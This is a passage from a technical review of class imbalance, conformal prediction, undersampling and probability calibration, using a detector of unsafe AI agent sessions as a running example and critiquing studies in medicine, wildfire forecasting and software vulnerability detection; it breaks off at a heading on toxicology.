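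That guarantee does not apply to each class separately. At a prevalence of 0.1%, giving every session the set "safe" would achieve 99.9% coverage without covering any unsafe session. Class-conditional conformal prediction solves this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class from its known cases. For 90% coverage, it needs at least nine known unsafe sessions, because with fewer it must include "unsafe" in every set.

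*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared ordinary and class-conditional conformal prediction on 15 data sets with seven types of model. With a coverage target of 90%, the ordinary method covered an average of 30.5% of minority cases, and the class-conditional method covered 92.2%. On a data set of truck failures with a prevalence of 1.7%, the figures were 0.8% and about 90%.

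The improvement in conformal coverage came with many more abstentions. If a set with both labels or neither counts as no answer, the share of cases answered fell from 87.5% to 61.7%. These two measures can also differ widely for a single detector. If the agent detector's abstentions are sets containing both labels, its conformal coverage of unsafe sessions is 93%, but it gives a definite answer for only 70% of them.

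Singh and colleagues argue that sending the unanswered cases to people lowers total costs, but their figures support this only when review is cheap. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 10, they report a mean cost per case of 0.143 for the class-conditional method and 0.340 for a cost-based threshold without abstention. The 0.143 appears to leave out the cost of reviews. Since 38.3% of cases go to review, the method saves money only if a review costs less than (0.340 − 0.143) / 0.383, or about half as much as a false alarm. Elsewhere the paper gives the threshold's mean cost as 0.510, which would raise the limit to 0.96. Under either figure, the method would not save money for a company whose reviews cost as much as its false alarms.

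Ordinary conformal coverage also depends on prevalence. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three classes whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and the prediction sets no longer reached their target coverage. Weighting each calibration case by the new share of its class divided by the old one restored coverage. When the new shares are unknown, developers can estimate these weights from unlabelled new cases, though this worked slightly less well in a test on wine-quality data. Class-conditional sets do not need the weights as long as the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas caution that with only two classes, a method that often returns both labels may be less useful than well-calibrated probabilities.

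### Sessions that nobody monitors

In discussions of AI agents, coverage can also mean the share of traffic that a monitor sees at all, or the range of tools that a detector can handle. Unmonitored sessions do not appear in the detector's test results, but they reduce the number of unsafe sessions it catches:

share of unsafe sessions caught = share monitored × share answered × sensitivity among those answered

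All three factors refer to unsafe sessions. If the company monitors a random 80% of its sessions with the abstaining detector and nobody reviews the abstentions, it catches 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 50%, of unsafe sessions. The share will be lower if the unmonitored sessions are unsafe more often than average, for example because they run on older systems with wide permissions.

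## What undersampling the training set does to each measure

A company that wants its detector to catch more unsafe sessions may train it on fewer safe ones. Unsafe sessions then make up a larger share of the training data than of real traffic, so the detector gives every session a higher probability of being unsafe. If the detector fits its training data perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the exact change in each probability. The higher probabilities raise sensitivity and lower specificity at any fixed threshold.

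### How far the probabilities move

Take a large group of sessions that look identical to the detector, and let p be the share of them that are unsafe. Developers who keep every unsafe session and each safe one with probability β are left with p unsafe sessions for every β(1 − p) safe ones. The share of unsafe sessions in what remains is

p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

The odds of being unsafe were p / (1 − p), and they are now p / (β(1 − p)), which is the old odds divided by β. Taking logarithms gives

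ln[p_s / (1 − p_s)] = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln β

Because β is below 1, −ln β is positive. Keeping one negative in 99 adds about 4.6 to the log-odds of every case. Adding the same constant to every case does not change their order, so AUROC and average precision stay the same, provided the test set keeps its original class mix.

Undersampling raises some probabilities more than others. *Modeling Surrender Risk in Life Insurance* (Kiermayer, 2021) proves that p_s is always higher than p and that it rises most steeply where p is low. With β = 1/99, true probabilities of 0.1% and 1% become 9% and 50%, while 50% and 90% become 99.0% and 99.9%. Insurers need these probabilities to decide how much capital to hold in case customers cancel their policies early. If every policy had a 2% chance of cancellation, a model trained on equal classes would predict a 50% chance.

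In *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) call this distortion the warping effect and study how it and random error in the estimates together affect the ranking. With β = 1/99, undersampling multiplies small differences in p between cases by almost 99 when p is close to zero, but shrinks them to about a twenty-fifth of their size when p is 0.5. Random error usually grows too, because the model has fewer cases to learn from, and a wider gap makes two cases easier to rank correctly only if the error grows by a smaller factor than the gap.

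### An example with normal scores

Suppose a model has to classify cases by a single measurement x, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. The variance is 1 in both classes and the prevalence is 1%. Under these assumptions a positive is exp(2x − 2) times as likely as a negative to have the value x, so a perfect model gives

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln(1/99) + 2x − 2

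The probability reaches 0.5 where the log-odds are zero, at x = 3.30. Only 9.7% of positives score that high. If the developers keep ten negatives for each positive, 1/10 replaces 1/99 in the equation and the cut-off falls to x = 2.15. With one negative for each positive it falls to x = 1, halfway between the two means. The table gives the results on cases with the original 1% prevalence, always with a threshold of 0.5 on the model's own output:

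| | All negatives (99 per positive) | 10 negatives per positive | 1 negative per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate β | 1 | 0.101 | 0.0101 |
| Cut-off on x | 3.30 | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Same cut-off as a threshold on the original model | 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity | 0.097 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Specificity | 0.9995 | 0.984 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| PPV | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
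| NPV | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.9% | 84.1% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average precision | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In 100,000 cases, 1,000 of them positive, the first model finds 97 positives with 48 false alarms, the second finds 440 with about 1,560, and the third finds 841 with about 15,700. The third model would seem by far the best to someone who read only the balanced accuracies and by far the worst to someone who read only the PPVs, even though all three models rank the cases identically.

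The developers could have produced every column from the first model by moving its threshold. The new score p_s equals 0.5 when p = β(1 − p), which means that

p = β / (1 + β)

With ten negatives per positive, β is 10/99 and the equivalent threshold is 10/109, or 0.092. The log-odds at that probability are ln(10/99), and the first model's equation then gives x = 2.15, the same cut-off as before. The two classifiers flag the same cases, so every measure calculated from the four counts is the same for both.

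Undersampling to equal classes sets β to π / (1 − π), which makes β / (1 + β) equal to π. Balanced accuracy is highest at this threshold, which explains why studies that balance their training data and report balanced accuracy so often find an improvement. Undersampling beyond equal classes lowers balanced accuracy again. With two positives for every negative, the example would have a sensitivity of 0.91, a specificity of 0.74 and a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

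A fair test of undersampling therefore compares the new model with the original model at a threshold of β / (1 + β), not 0.5. Any remaining difference comes from the training itself. Real data usually show some difference, because a model fitted to fewer cases is noisier and, with many learning algorithms, undersampling does not simply add a constant to the log-odds.

### Setting the threshold through the class mix

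Some older programs output only a yes or a no, at a built-in threshold of 0.5. Their users can still obtain a different threshold by changing the training data, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule. To make a program with a fixed threshold t₀ act as if its threshold were t, multiply the number of negatives by

t / (1 − t) × (1 − t₀) / t₀

When t₀ is 0.5, the second factor is 1. Suppose the agent company considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms. By the earlier cost rule, it should then flag sessions with a probability above 1/101. The combined factor is 1/100, so the company should keep 999 of the 99,900 safe sessions, or about ten for each unsafe one. Cutting the safe sessions to 100 would be right only if a miss were as bad as 999 false alarms. If the program accepts weights, the company can instead give each safe session a weight of 1/100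 and delete none.

Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as they are and then choosing the threshold from the predicted probabilities. He argues that changing the class mix has little effect on what standard algorithms learn. A Bayesian classifier, for instance, models each class separately, so removing negatives at random changes only its estimate of how common each class is.

The effect on decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it, is less straightforward. An algorithm grows the tree by choosing tests that separate the classes well. Elkan proves that one measure of separation, based on the square root of p(1 − p), leads to the same tests whatever the class mix, and he expects other common measures to behave similarly. But many algorithms then prune the tree by removing branches that do not seem to reduce errors. If one class is rare, C4.5, a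 widely used tree algorithm, often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class.

Moving the threshold cannot help such a tree, because every case has the same score. This may be what happened to Perveen and colleagues' first tree, which ranked the highest-risk patients barely better than chance until they balanced the data. In such cases, undersampling can really improve the ranking, and so can turning off pruning. Elkan cites experiments in which unpruned trees with smoothed probabilities did best.

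### Recovering the original probabilities

Solving the first equation for p gives the correction:

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1)

The table applies it to models trained on equal classes, one from data with a prevalence of 1% and the other from the agent sessions, where it is 0.1%:

| Score after undersampling | True probability, β = 1/99 | True probability, β = 1/999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
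| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

Only about one in eleven sessions that the agent detector scores at 0.99 would be unsafe, although an analyst who read the score as a probability would expect nearly all of them to be.

Several researchers have derived this correction in different forms. Elkan's version converts probabilities from any old prevalence b to any new prevalence b′. Written in odds, it is

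new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

It requires the cases within each class to have the same distribution before and after, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also needed to reweight their prediction sets. Random undersampling meets this condition because the chance of deleting a case depends only on its class.

In the same year, the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng published *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), which gives a correction for logistic regression on rare events such as wars. This model treats the log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the intercept. Undersampling leaves the weights unchanged on average and adds −ln β to the intercept, so researchers only need to subtract that amount from the fitted intercept.

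Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) described how to adjust the probabilities estimated by any classifier for a new prevalence. If the new prevalence is unknown, their procedure starts from a guess, corrects the probabilities, takes their average over the new cases as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. In *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) derived the formula in terms of β and applied it to a random forest, a support vector machine and a boosted logistic model.

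The formula needs no further data because the developers know β. However, it restores the prevalence of the original training set. If unsafe sessions have since become more common, the company has to apply Elkan's version with the new prevalence. The correction does not change the order of the cases, so it makes no difference to a team that reads the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions regardless of their probabilities.

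### Errors that the formula magnifies

All of this assumes that the model gives correct probabilities for the undersampled data. Real models often don't, and the correction can turn a moderate error into a large one. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, simulated two typical distortions. One model pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, and another pushed them towards 0.5. Their formulas give these results for a single case at a sampling rate of 0.02125:

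| | Score on undersampled data | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0.80 | 7.8% |
| Model that pushes towards 0 and 1 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Model that pushes towards 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.6% |

The first distorted score is about a fifth too high, but the corrected probability is almost four times too high. The formula enlarges errors near the top of the scale because it spreads a narrow range of high scores over most of the range from 0 to 1. For scores close to 1, it multiplies small errors by almost 1/β.

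The corrected average also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose one model gives two cases scores of 0.5 each, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both models' scores average 0.5, but with β = 1/99 the corrected averages are 0.01 and 0.042.

### Random forests

This property causes trouble for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the training data. At each split, the algorithm considers a random subset of the input variables, and the user chooses how many. The more variables it considers, the more alike the trees become, and averaging similar trees gives more extreme predictions.

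Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, measured the effect on simulated data with β = 0.03. Before correction, a forest that considered two variables at each split and one that considered ten had almost identical average predictions. Their highest predictions were 0.952 and 0.984, respectively. Correction lowered these to 0.373 and 0.649, and the second forest's average prediction was then 4.9% higher than the first's.

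The differences were larger in data on human-caused wildfires in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta. Each case was an area of 10 by 10 kilometres on one day, and 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. The researchers trained forests of 500 trees on data from 1996 to 2011, with sampling rates from 0.01 to 0.10 and between 1 and 15 variables at each split. They corrected each prediction with the formula, then added the predictions up to predict the number of fires from 2012 to 2016. The highest total was more than 40% above the lowest. If an agency used these totals to decide how many crews to hire, its decision would depend on how the forest was tuned. With a sampling rate of 0.001, some forests predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred.

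Phelps and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the trees. In simulated data, single trees grown until they fitted the training set exactly gave predictions that averaged up to 23% above the true average. This bias nearly disappeared when the classes were equal in size, so a higher sampling rate, which leaves the training data less balanced, could lead to higher totals. The finding contradicts the common belief that trees neglect the rare class, but the evidence for the bias is mixed. It was at most about 4% when the simulated inputs followed normal distributions, and in the wildfire data the relationship with the sampling rate reversed in some versions of the model. The effect of the number of variables was much more consistent and appeared in both software packages they used.

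A variant called the balanced random forest raises a further problem because it draws a new balanced sample, with replacement, for every tree. Each tree therefore receives only about 63% of the positives, some of them more than once. Phelps and colleagues argue that the formula does not apply, since it assumes that every positive stays in the data. Their argument counts each positive only once. If one counts the repeated copies, the two classes are equal in size and the original β may still be roughly right, so the size of the error in practice is unclear.

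Comparing the average corrected probability with the observed prevalence, on cases with the original class mix, can reveal many of these failures. The two should be about equal. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) discusses the same issue in credit risk, where banks have to match predicted default rates to a target, and describes a case in which the standard correction misses that target. A model can pass this check and still overestimate some cases and underestimate others.

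### Synthetic positives

Developers can also balance the classes by adding positives. Including each positive 99 times has the same effect on the probabilities as keeping one negative in 99, so the formula still applies with β = 1/99. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new positives instead of copies. It picks a real positive and one of its k nearest positive neighbours (k = 5 by default), then places a new case at a random point on the line between them.

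Kiermayer treats SMOTE as equivalent to plain resampling, assuming that positives are equally dense throughout the small region around each real one. The assumption is plausible when a data set contains thousands of positives. When there are only a few dozen, described by many variables, the nearest neighbours may be far apart, and SMOTE may place synthetic positives between them where there are hardly any real ones. For example, two unsafe agent sessions might involve quite different attacks, and a point halfway between them might look like ordinary use.

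Interpolation also makes the positives less varied. Points halfway between two randomly chosen positives have, on average, half the variance of real ones. Using near neighbours reduces this effect but does not remove it. As a result, the change in log-odds differs from case to case, so no single value of β can undo it. Developers who use SMOTE and need probabilities have to calibrate the model on real cases.

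### Platt scaling after undersampling

The usual way to calibrate on real cases is Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines, whose outputs are not probabilities. Developers set aside labelled cases with the original class mix, run the model on them, and fit a logistic regression with the model's score as the only input:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × score

Many studies use this method after undersampling. Unlike the analytic formula, it can correct some of the model's own errors, and it does not require β. But Phelps and colleagues prove that it cannot be right if the model was perfect on the undersampled data. In that case the true relationship is

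ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln β + ln[p_s / (1 − p_s)]

This is a straight line in the log-odds of the score, whereas Platt scaling fits a straight line in the score. With β = 1/99, a Platt line that gives the correct probability at scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gives 13% at a score of 0.99, where the correct probability is 50%. Even at a score of 1, it gives less than 14%. A line fitted to real data would be somewhat different, but no line can match the whole curve, and the largest errors tend to fall on the cases most likely to be positive. In the simulation with the rarest events, Platt scaling severely underestimated the probabilities of those cases.

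Using the log-odds of the score as the input fixes this. For a perfect model, the right values are then a = ln β and b = 1, which reproduce the analytic formula. Other values of a and b can correct for simple errors.

Ordinary Platt scaling works if the correct probability on the undersampled data is an S-shaped logistic function of the model's score. The log-odds are then a straight line in the score, and undersampling only shifts that line by ln β. This is roughly true of models that push probabilities towards 0.5, such as random forests and boosted trees. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beta calibration* that Platt scaling was designed for scores that are normally distributed within each class. In the example above, Platt scaling would be exactly right if the developers applied it to the measurement x, with a = −6.6 and b = 2, but wrong if they applied it to the model's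 probabilities.

Phelps and colleagues compared the methods on simulated cases whose true probabilities they knew. They also tried isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, and a flexible version of Platt scaling that replaces the straight line with a smooth curve. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points when the average true probability was 2.1% and the calibration set had a million cases:

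| Method | Perfect model | Pushes towards 0.5 | Pushes towards 0 and 1 | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic formula | 0.00 | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling on the score | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling on the log-odds | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Smooth curve on the log-odds | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

No method beats the analytic formula for a perfect model, but in the third column the formula's typical error is more than twice the average probability. It does almost as well as the others when the errors are random, because no method based only on the score can remove random errors. The second row shows that after ordinary Platt scaling, the model that pushes predictions towards 0.5 looks better than the perfect one, so a team that compared only the final probabilities would choose the wrong model.

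The researchers then trained a small neural network to recognise one type of forest, which made up 7% of 38,500 cases. They kept a tenth of the negatives for training. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, Platt scaling on the log-odds scored 493, the analytic formula 500, isotonic regression 519 and ordinary Platt scaling 523. This order fits the theory for a network that was already close to calibrated on its own training data. But the results come from a single network and a test set with about 460 positives, so the difference between 493 and 500 means little.

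Phelps and colleagues recommend the smooth curve on the log-odds unless there is a specific reason to expect the S-shaped error. For random forests, they suggest either a modified form of Platt scaling or Kull and colleagues' beta calibration, which allows different slopes for ln(score) and ln(1 − score). When both slopes have magnitude 1, beta calibration reduces to the analytic formula. Neither method has yet been properly tested on forests trained on undersampled data.

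For very rare events, the number of positives in the calibration set limits the choice of method. With an average probability of 0.22%, a calibration set of 100,000 cases contained only about 220 positives. For the perfect model, the error was 0.02 percentage points with Platt scaling on the log-odds, 0.05 with the smooth curve and 0.08 with isotonic regression. At the agent company's prevalence of 0.1%, a calibration set of the same size would have about 100 unsafe sessions. The company should probably fit just the two numbers a and b, and use a more flexible curve only once it has labelled many more unsafe sessions.

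## Experiments on undersampling and calibration

If these derivations hold for real models, undersampling to equal classes should raise every predicted log-odds by about −ln β, leave the ranking of cases no better, and increase sensitivity no more than lowering the threshold would. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested all three predictions for logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*.

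### A model for ovarian cancer

The researchers used the records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 658 (20%). The models predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's diameter and the number of papillary structures, which are small projections of tissue. The researchers trained the models on data from 2,695 women and tested them on the other 674. They fitted ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression, a version that penalises large weights to reduce overfitting. They trained both on the original data and on three balanced versions, made by random undersampling, by copying random positives (random oversampling) and by SMOTE.

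AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 regardless of the training data, so balancing did not improve the ranking. To measure calibration, the researchers took the equation for Platt scaling on the log-odds and fitted it to the test cases. With the slope b fixed at 1, the constant a is the calibration intercept, which is 0 if the scores are right on average and negative if they are too high. When b is fitted too, it is the calibration slope, which is below 1 if the scores are too close to 0 and 1.

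After undersampling, the expected intercept is ln β. The training set had 518 women with cancer and 2,177 without, so β is 518 / 2,177 and ln β is −1.44. Ordinary logistic regression had an intercept of 0.06 when trained on all the women and −1.50 after undersampling. Its slope also fell, from 0.99 to 0.85. A constant shift would not change the slope, so this fall probably reflects overfitting to a training set of 1,036 women instead of 2,695.

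At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on all the women had a specificity of 96% but detected only 29% to 31% of the cancers. The balanced models detected far more at the same threshold, as did the original models when the researchers lowered their threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data. In both cases, sensitivity was between 69% and 75% and specificity was between 74% and 78%.

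### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity do not show whether a model leads to better decisions. For this the researchers used net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives according to their cost:

net benefit = [TP − t / (1 − t) × FP] / N

Here t is the lowest probability at which the user would act. By the earlier cost rule, t / (1 − t) equals c_FP / c_FN, the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Flagging no one has a net benefit of 0, so a model is worth using only if its net benefit is greater than both 0 and the net benefit of flagging everyone.

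The agent detector has 90 true positives and 999 false positives in 100,000 sessions. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the numerator is 90 − 999/100, or about 80, so the detector is worth as much as one that finds 80 unsafe sessions without any false alarms. If a miss is only as bad as nine false alarms, so that t is 10%, the numerator is 90 − 111, or −21, and the company would be better off without the detector.

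In the ovarian data, balancing reduced net benefit, which became negative at thresholds of 0.3 and above. The published error rates imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, the logistic model trained on all the women found about 43 cancers in the test set with 21 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.03. Even the best rates reported for the balanced models imply about 105 cancers found and 117 false alarms, for a net benefit of −0.02.

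Those extra flags are acceptable to a doctor who would refer any woman with at least a 19% chance of cancer, since the same 105 and 117 then give a net benefit of 0.11. The harm comes from treating a score of 0.5 as an even chance when the true probability is about 19%.

### Simulations with few positives

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 combinations of prevalence (1%, 10% or 30%), training set size (2,500 or 5,000) and number of predictors (3 to 24), with 2,000 runs of each. After balancing, the median calibration intercepts were −4.5 or lower at 1% prevalence, −2.1 or lower at 10% and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The corresponding values of ln β are −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85.

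Balancing did not raise the median AUROC in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, most of all when the event was rare, the training set was small and there were many predictors. In the most extreme scenario, undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge. In the other scenarios, adjusting the model's intercept on the original training data brought the median calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

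These simulations favoured training on all the data in one respect, because the researchers generated the outcomes with a logistic function of the same predictors that the model used. The model therefore had exactly the right form and needed only enough cases to estimate its weights. Real data rarely match a model's form so exactly, and other algorithms may respond differently to the class mix.

### Machine-learning models

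*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) compared six algorithms. Four were logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other two, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample the data internally. The researchers simulated 18 scenarios with prevalences of 50%, 20% and 2%, and gave positives and negatives different variances, so that logistic regression no longer had exactly the right form.

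The results for four of the algorithms at 2% prevalence, with eight predictors and about 36 positives among 1,797 training cases, were:

| Algorithm | AUROC, all data | AUROC, undersampled | Slope, all data | Slope, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.18 |
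| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The gains for support vector machines and random forests are improvements in ranking, which changing the threshold could not produce. But they mostly made up for poor performance on the full data. Plain logistic regression on all the data also reached 0.84, so a user free to choose the algorithm would have gained nothing by undersampling. The gains were also much smaller at 20% prevalence, where undersampling raised the support vector machine from 0.82 to 0.85 and the random forest from 0.82 to 0.83. With eight predictors, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which are designed for unequal classes, ranked cases slightly worse than logistic regression, although they did better with 16.

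Undersampling greatly worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). At 2% prevalence, assigning every case a probability of zero gives a Brier score of 0.02. The four algorithms in the table also scored 0.02 when trained on all the data, but between 0.17 and 0.21 after undersampling.

Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated the models by adjusting the intercept. The Brier scores became similar again, but the slopes did not change, and they concluded that recalibration often fails to restore calibration. This conclusion applies only to intercept adjustment. Platt scaling on the log-odds also fits a slope, so it could correct the slope of 0.54 for logistic regression, though it could not recover the lost AUROC. The researchers also adjusted the intercepts on the same cases they used for evaluation, so results on separate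 cases would be slightly worse.

They repeated the comparison on 34,098 intensive-care patients in Boston, 17% of whom died within 90 days of admission. The training set had only 976 patients and 166 deaths. Every balanced model overestimated the risk of death. Balancing slightly improved the ranking for support vector machines and worsened it for all the other algorithms, including random forests, whose ranking it had improved in the simulations. A random forest trained on the original data ranked patients best.

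### Ten clinical data sets

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real data. They retrained clinical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the class mix in the training data. Prevalence ranged from 1.9% to 34.9% before balancing, and they always made the two classes equal in size. The table shows the effect of undersampling on one model from each of seven data sets. The expected change in the calibration intercept is ln β. The positives are those in the whole data set, before it was split into training and test cases.

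| Outcome and model | Positives | Prevalence | Expected change in intercept | Measured change | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, logistic regression | 150–180 | about 3% | −3.5 | −0.36 | 0.73, 0.65 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 380 | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.29 | 0.76, 0.74 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 490 | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.17 | 0.76, 0.75 |
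| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 1,800 | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.22 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 2,800 | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.11 | 0.89, 0.88 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 35,000 | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.74 | 0.83, 0.82 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | 68,000 | 1.85% | −3.97 | −0.93 | 0.88, 0.91 |

In five of the seven rows, the measured change is within 0.1 of ln β, so the simple formula works well for boosted trees and a neural network as well as for logistic regression. But it fails for one data set not in the table, on weekly low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, where the intercept of the XGBoost model changed by −0.90 instead of the predicted −2.24. The stated prevalence of 9.6% for that data set may be wrong, because a calibrated model should have a Brier score of at most 0.087 at that prevalence, and the apparently well-calibrated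 original model scored 0.138.

The model for cardiovascular death probably deviates for another reason. Its intercept was −3.30 even before resampling, about what equal classes would produce, so the original model had probably already given extra weight to the deaths. This makes it useful for testing the effect of deleting cases separately from the effect of balancing the classes. Random oversampling, which balances the classes without deleting any cases, left AUROC at 0.73, while undersampling lowered it to 0.65.

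Across the 15 combinations of model and data set, the median change in AUROC after undersampling was −0.004, which could easily be chance. AUROC rose in only one combination, the random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care, and average precision did not rise in any. For that random forest, average precision fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so undersampling improved the ranking overall but worsened it near the top. A hospital that can respond to only a few alarms would probably be worse off with undersampling.

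Andersen and colleagues recommend moving the threshold instead of resampling, but they did not compare the two. They also note that a milder ratio, such as one positive to four negatives, might distort the probabilities less.

### Tree ensembles

Methods of balancing that are equivalent for logistic regression can have very different effects on decision trees. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public data sets, with ratios of negatives to positives from 1.9 to 70. Liu measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the cases into ten bins by score and averages the differences between each bin's mean score and its share of positives, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

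Undersampling increased the ECE on every data set and raised the mean from 0.052 to 0.186. The mean rose only to 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with random oversampling and 0.058 with more weight on the positives. Weighting and copying should shift the log-odds as much as undersampling does, but they probably had less effect here because the forests used fully grown trees, which keep splitting until each final group contains one class. Copying or weighting the positives hardly changes such groups, whereas deleting negatives removes the cases that would have separated one positive from another. Carriero and colleagues similarly found that random forests often stayed well calibrated after random oversampling in their simulations, although not in the intensive-care data.

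Liu therefore recommends class weights when users need calibrated probabilities. That is reasonable for these trees, but not for logistic regression, where weights move the intercept just as undersampling would.

The largest error was on a yeast data set with 34 positives among 2,417 cases, where undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a balanced random subsample of the same size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that subsample was also undersampled, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training set size from that of the class mix. The class mix alone could explain most of the error. If scores were too high in every bin, an ECE of 0.395 means that the average score was about 0.41, although only 1.4% of cases were positive. A model that learned nothing from a training set with equal classes would give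 an average score of 0.5.

In another experiment, Liu applied the analytic correction to gradient boosting after SMOTE. The correction raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression on held-out cases reduced it to 0.026. Liu concludes that the correction fails because SMOTE changes the distribution of the positives. That agrees with the theory, but the test is weak because gradient boosting had an ECE of 0.082 on the original data. Even a perfect correction for the class mix would have left most of the error. Liu did not test recalibration on the undersampled models.

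### Reported gains in F1 and recall

Many studies nevertheless report that undersampling helps. In Liu's experiments, it raised the mean F1 score from 0.530 to 0.555, more than any other method. Both figures apparently use a threshold of 0.5. But AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.839 and average precision from 0.606 to 0.585, so the models trained on all the data ranked cases better. They would probably have reached an F1 score of 0.555 at a lower threshold.

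Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, adapted two code language models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, to find vulnerable functions in C programs. On their largest data set, with 12,460 vulnerable functions and 14,858 secure ones, undersampling raised CodeBERT's recall from 32% to 47% and its F1 from 0.43 to 0.53. Flagging every function as vulnerable would have given a higher F1, 0.63. The published precision implies that undersampling also raised the false-positive rate, from 13% to about 27%, so balanced accuracy rose only from 0.59 to 0.60.

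The change is also suspiciously large. The classes are so close to equal that undersampling adds less than 0.2 to the log-odds, and GraphCodeBERT's recall fell slightly on the same data. Each result comes from a single random seed, so much of the difference may be variation between training runs.

Guo and colleagues did include a comparison with threshold-moving, but the threshold-moving did not work. They searched for the best threshold between 0 and 1 on validation data, and on this data set the chosen threshold gave CodeBERT a recall of 5% and an F1 of 0.10. A threshold of 0 would have flagged essentially every function and scored about 0.63, so the search cannot have maximised F1 properly. They attribute such failures to differences between the validation and test data, but those differences should be small with a random split of 27,318 functions.

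Three smaller data sets, from the programs Asterisk, Pidgin and VLC, had 56, 29 and 43 vulnerable functions, so undersampling left between about 46 and 90 functions for training. When trained on all the data, CodeBERT found 13 of the 21 vulnerable functions in the three test sets and GraphCodeBERT found 11, but neither found any after undersampling.

Part of this failure may come from how the researchers chose which version of each model to keep. They saved the best version from 50 passes through the training data, and the models' default measure of performance is accuracy. If they chose by accuracy on validation data in which fewer than 1% of functions were vulnerable, they would have been more likely to keep a version that flagged nothing.

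### Undersampling in toxicology

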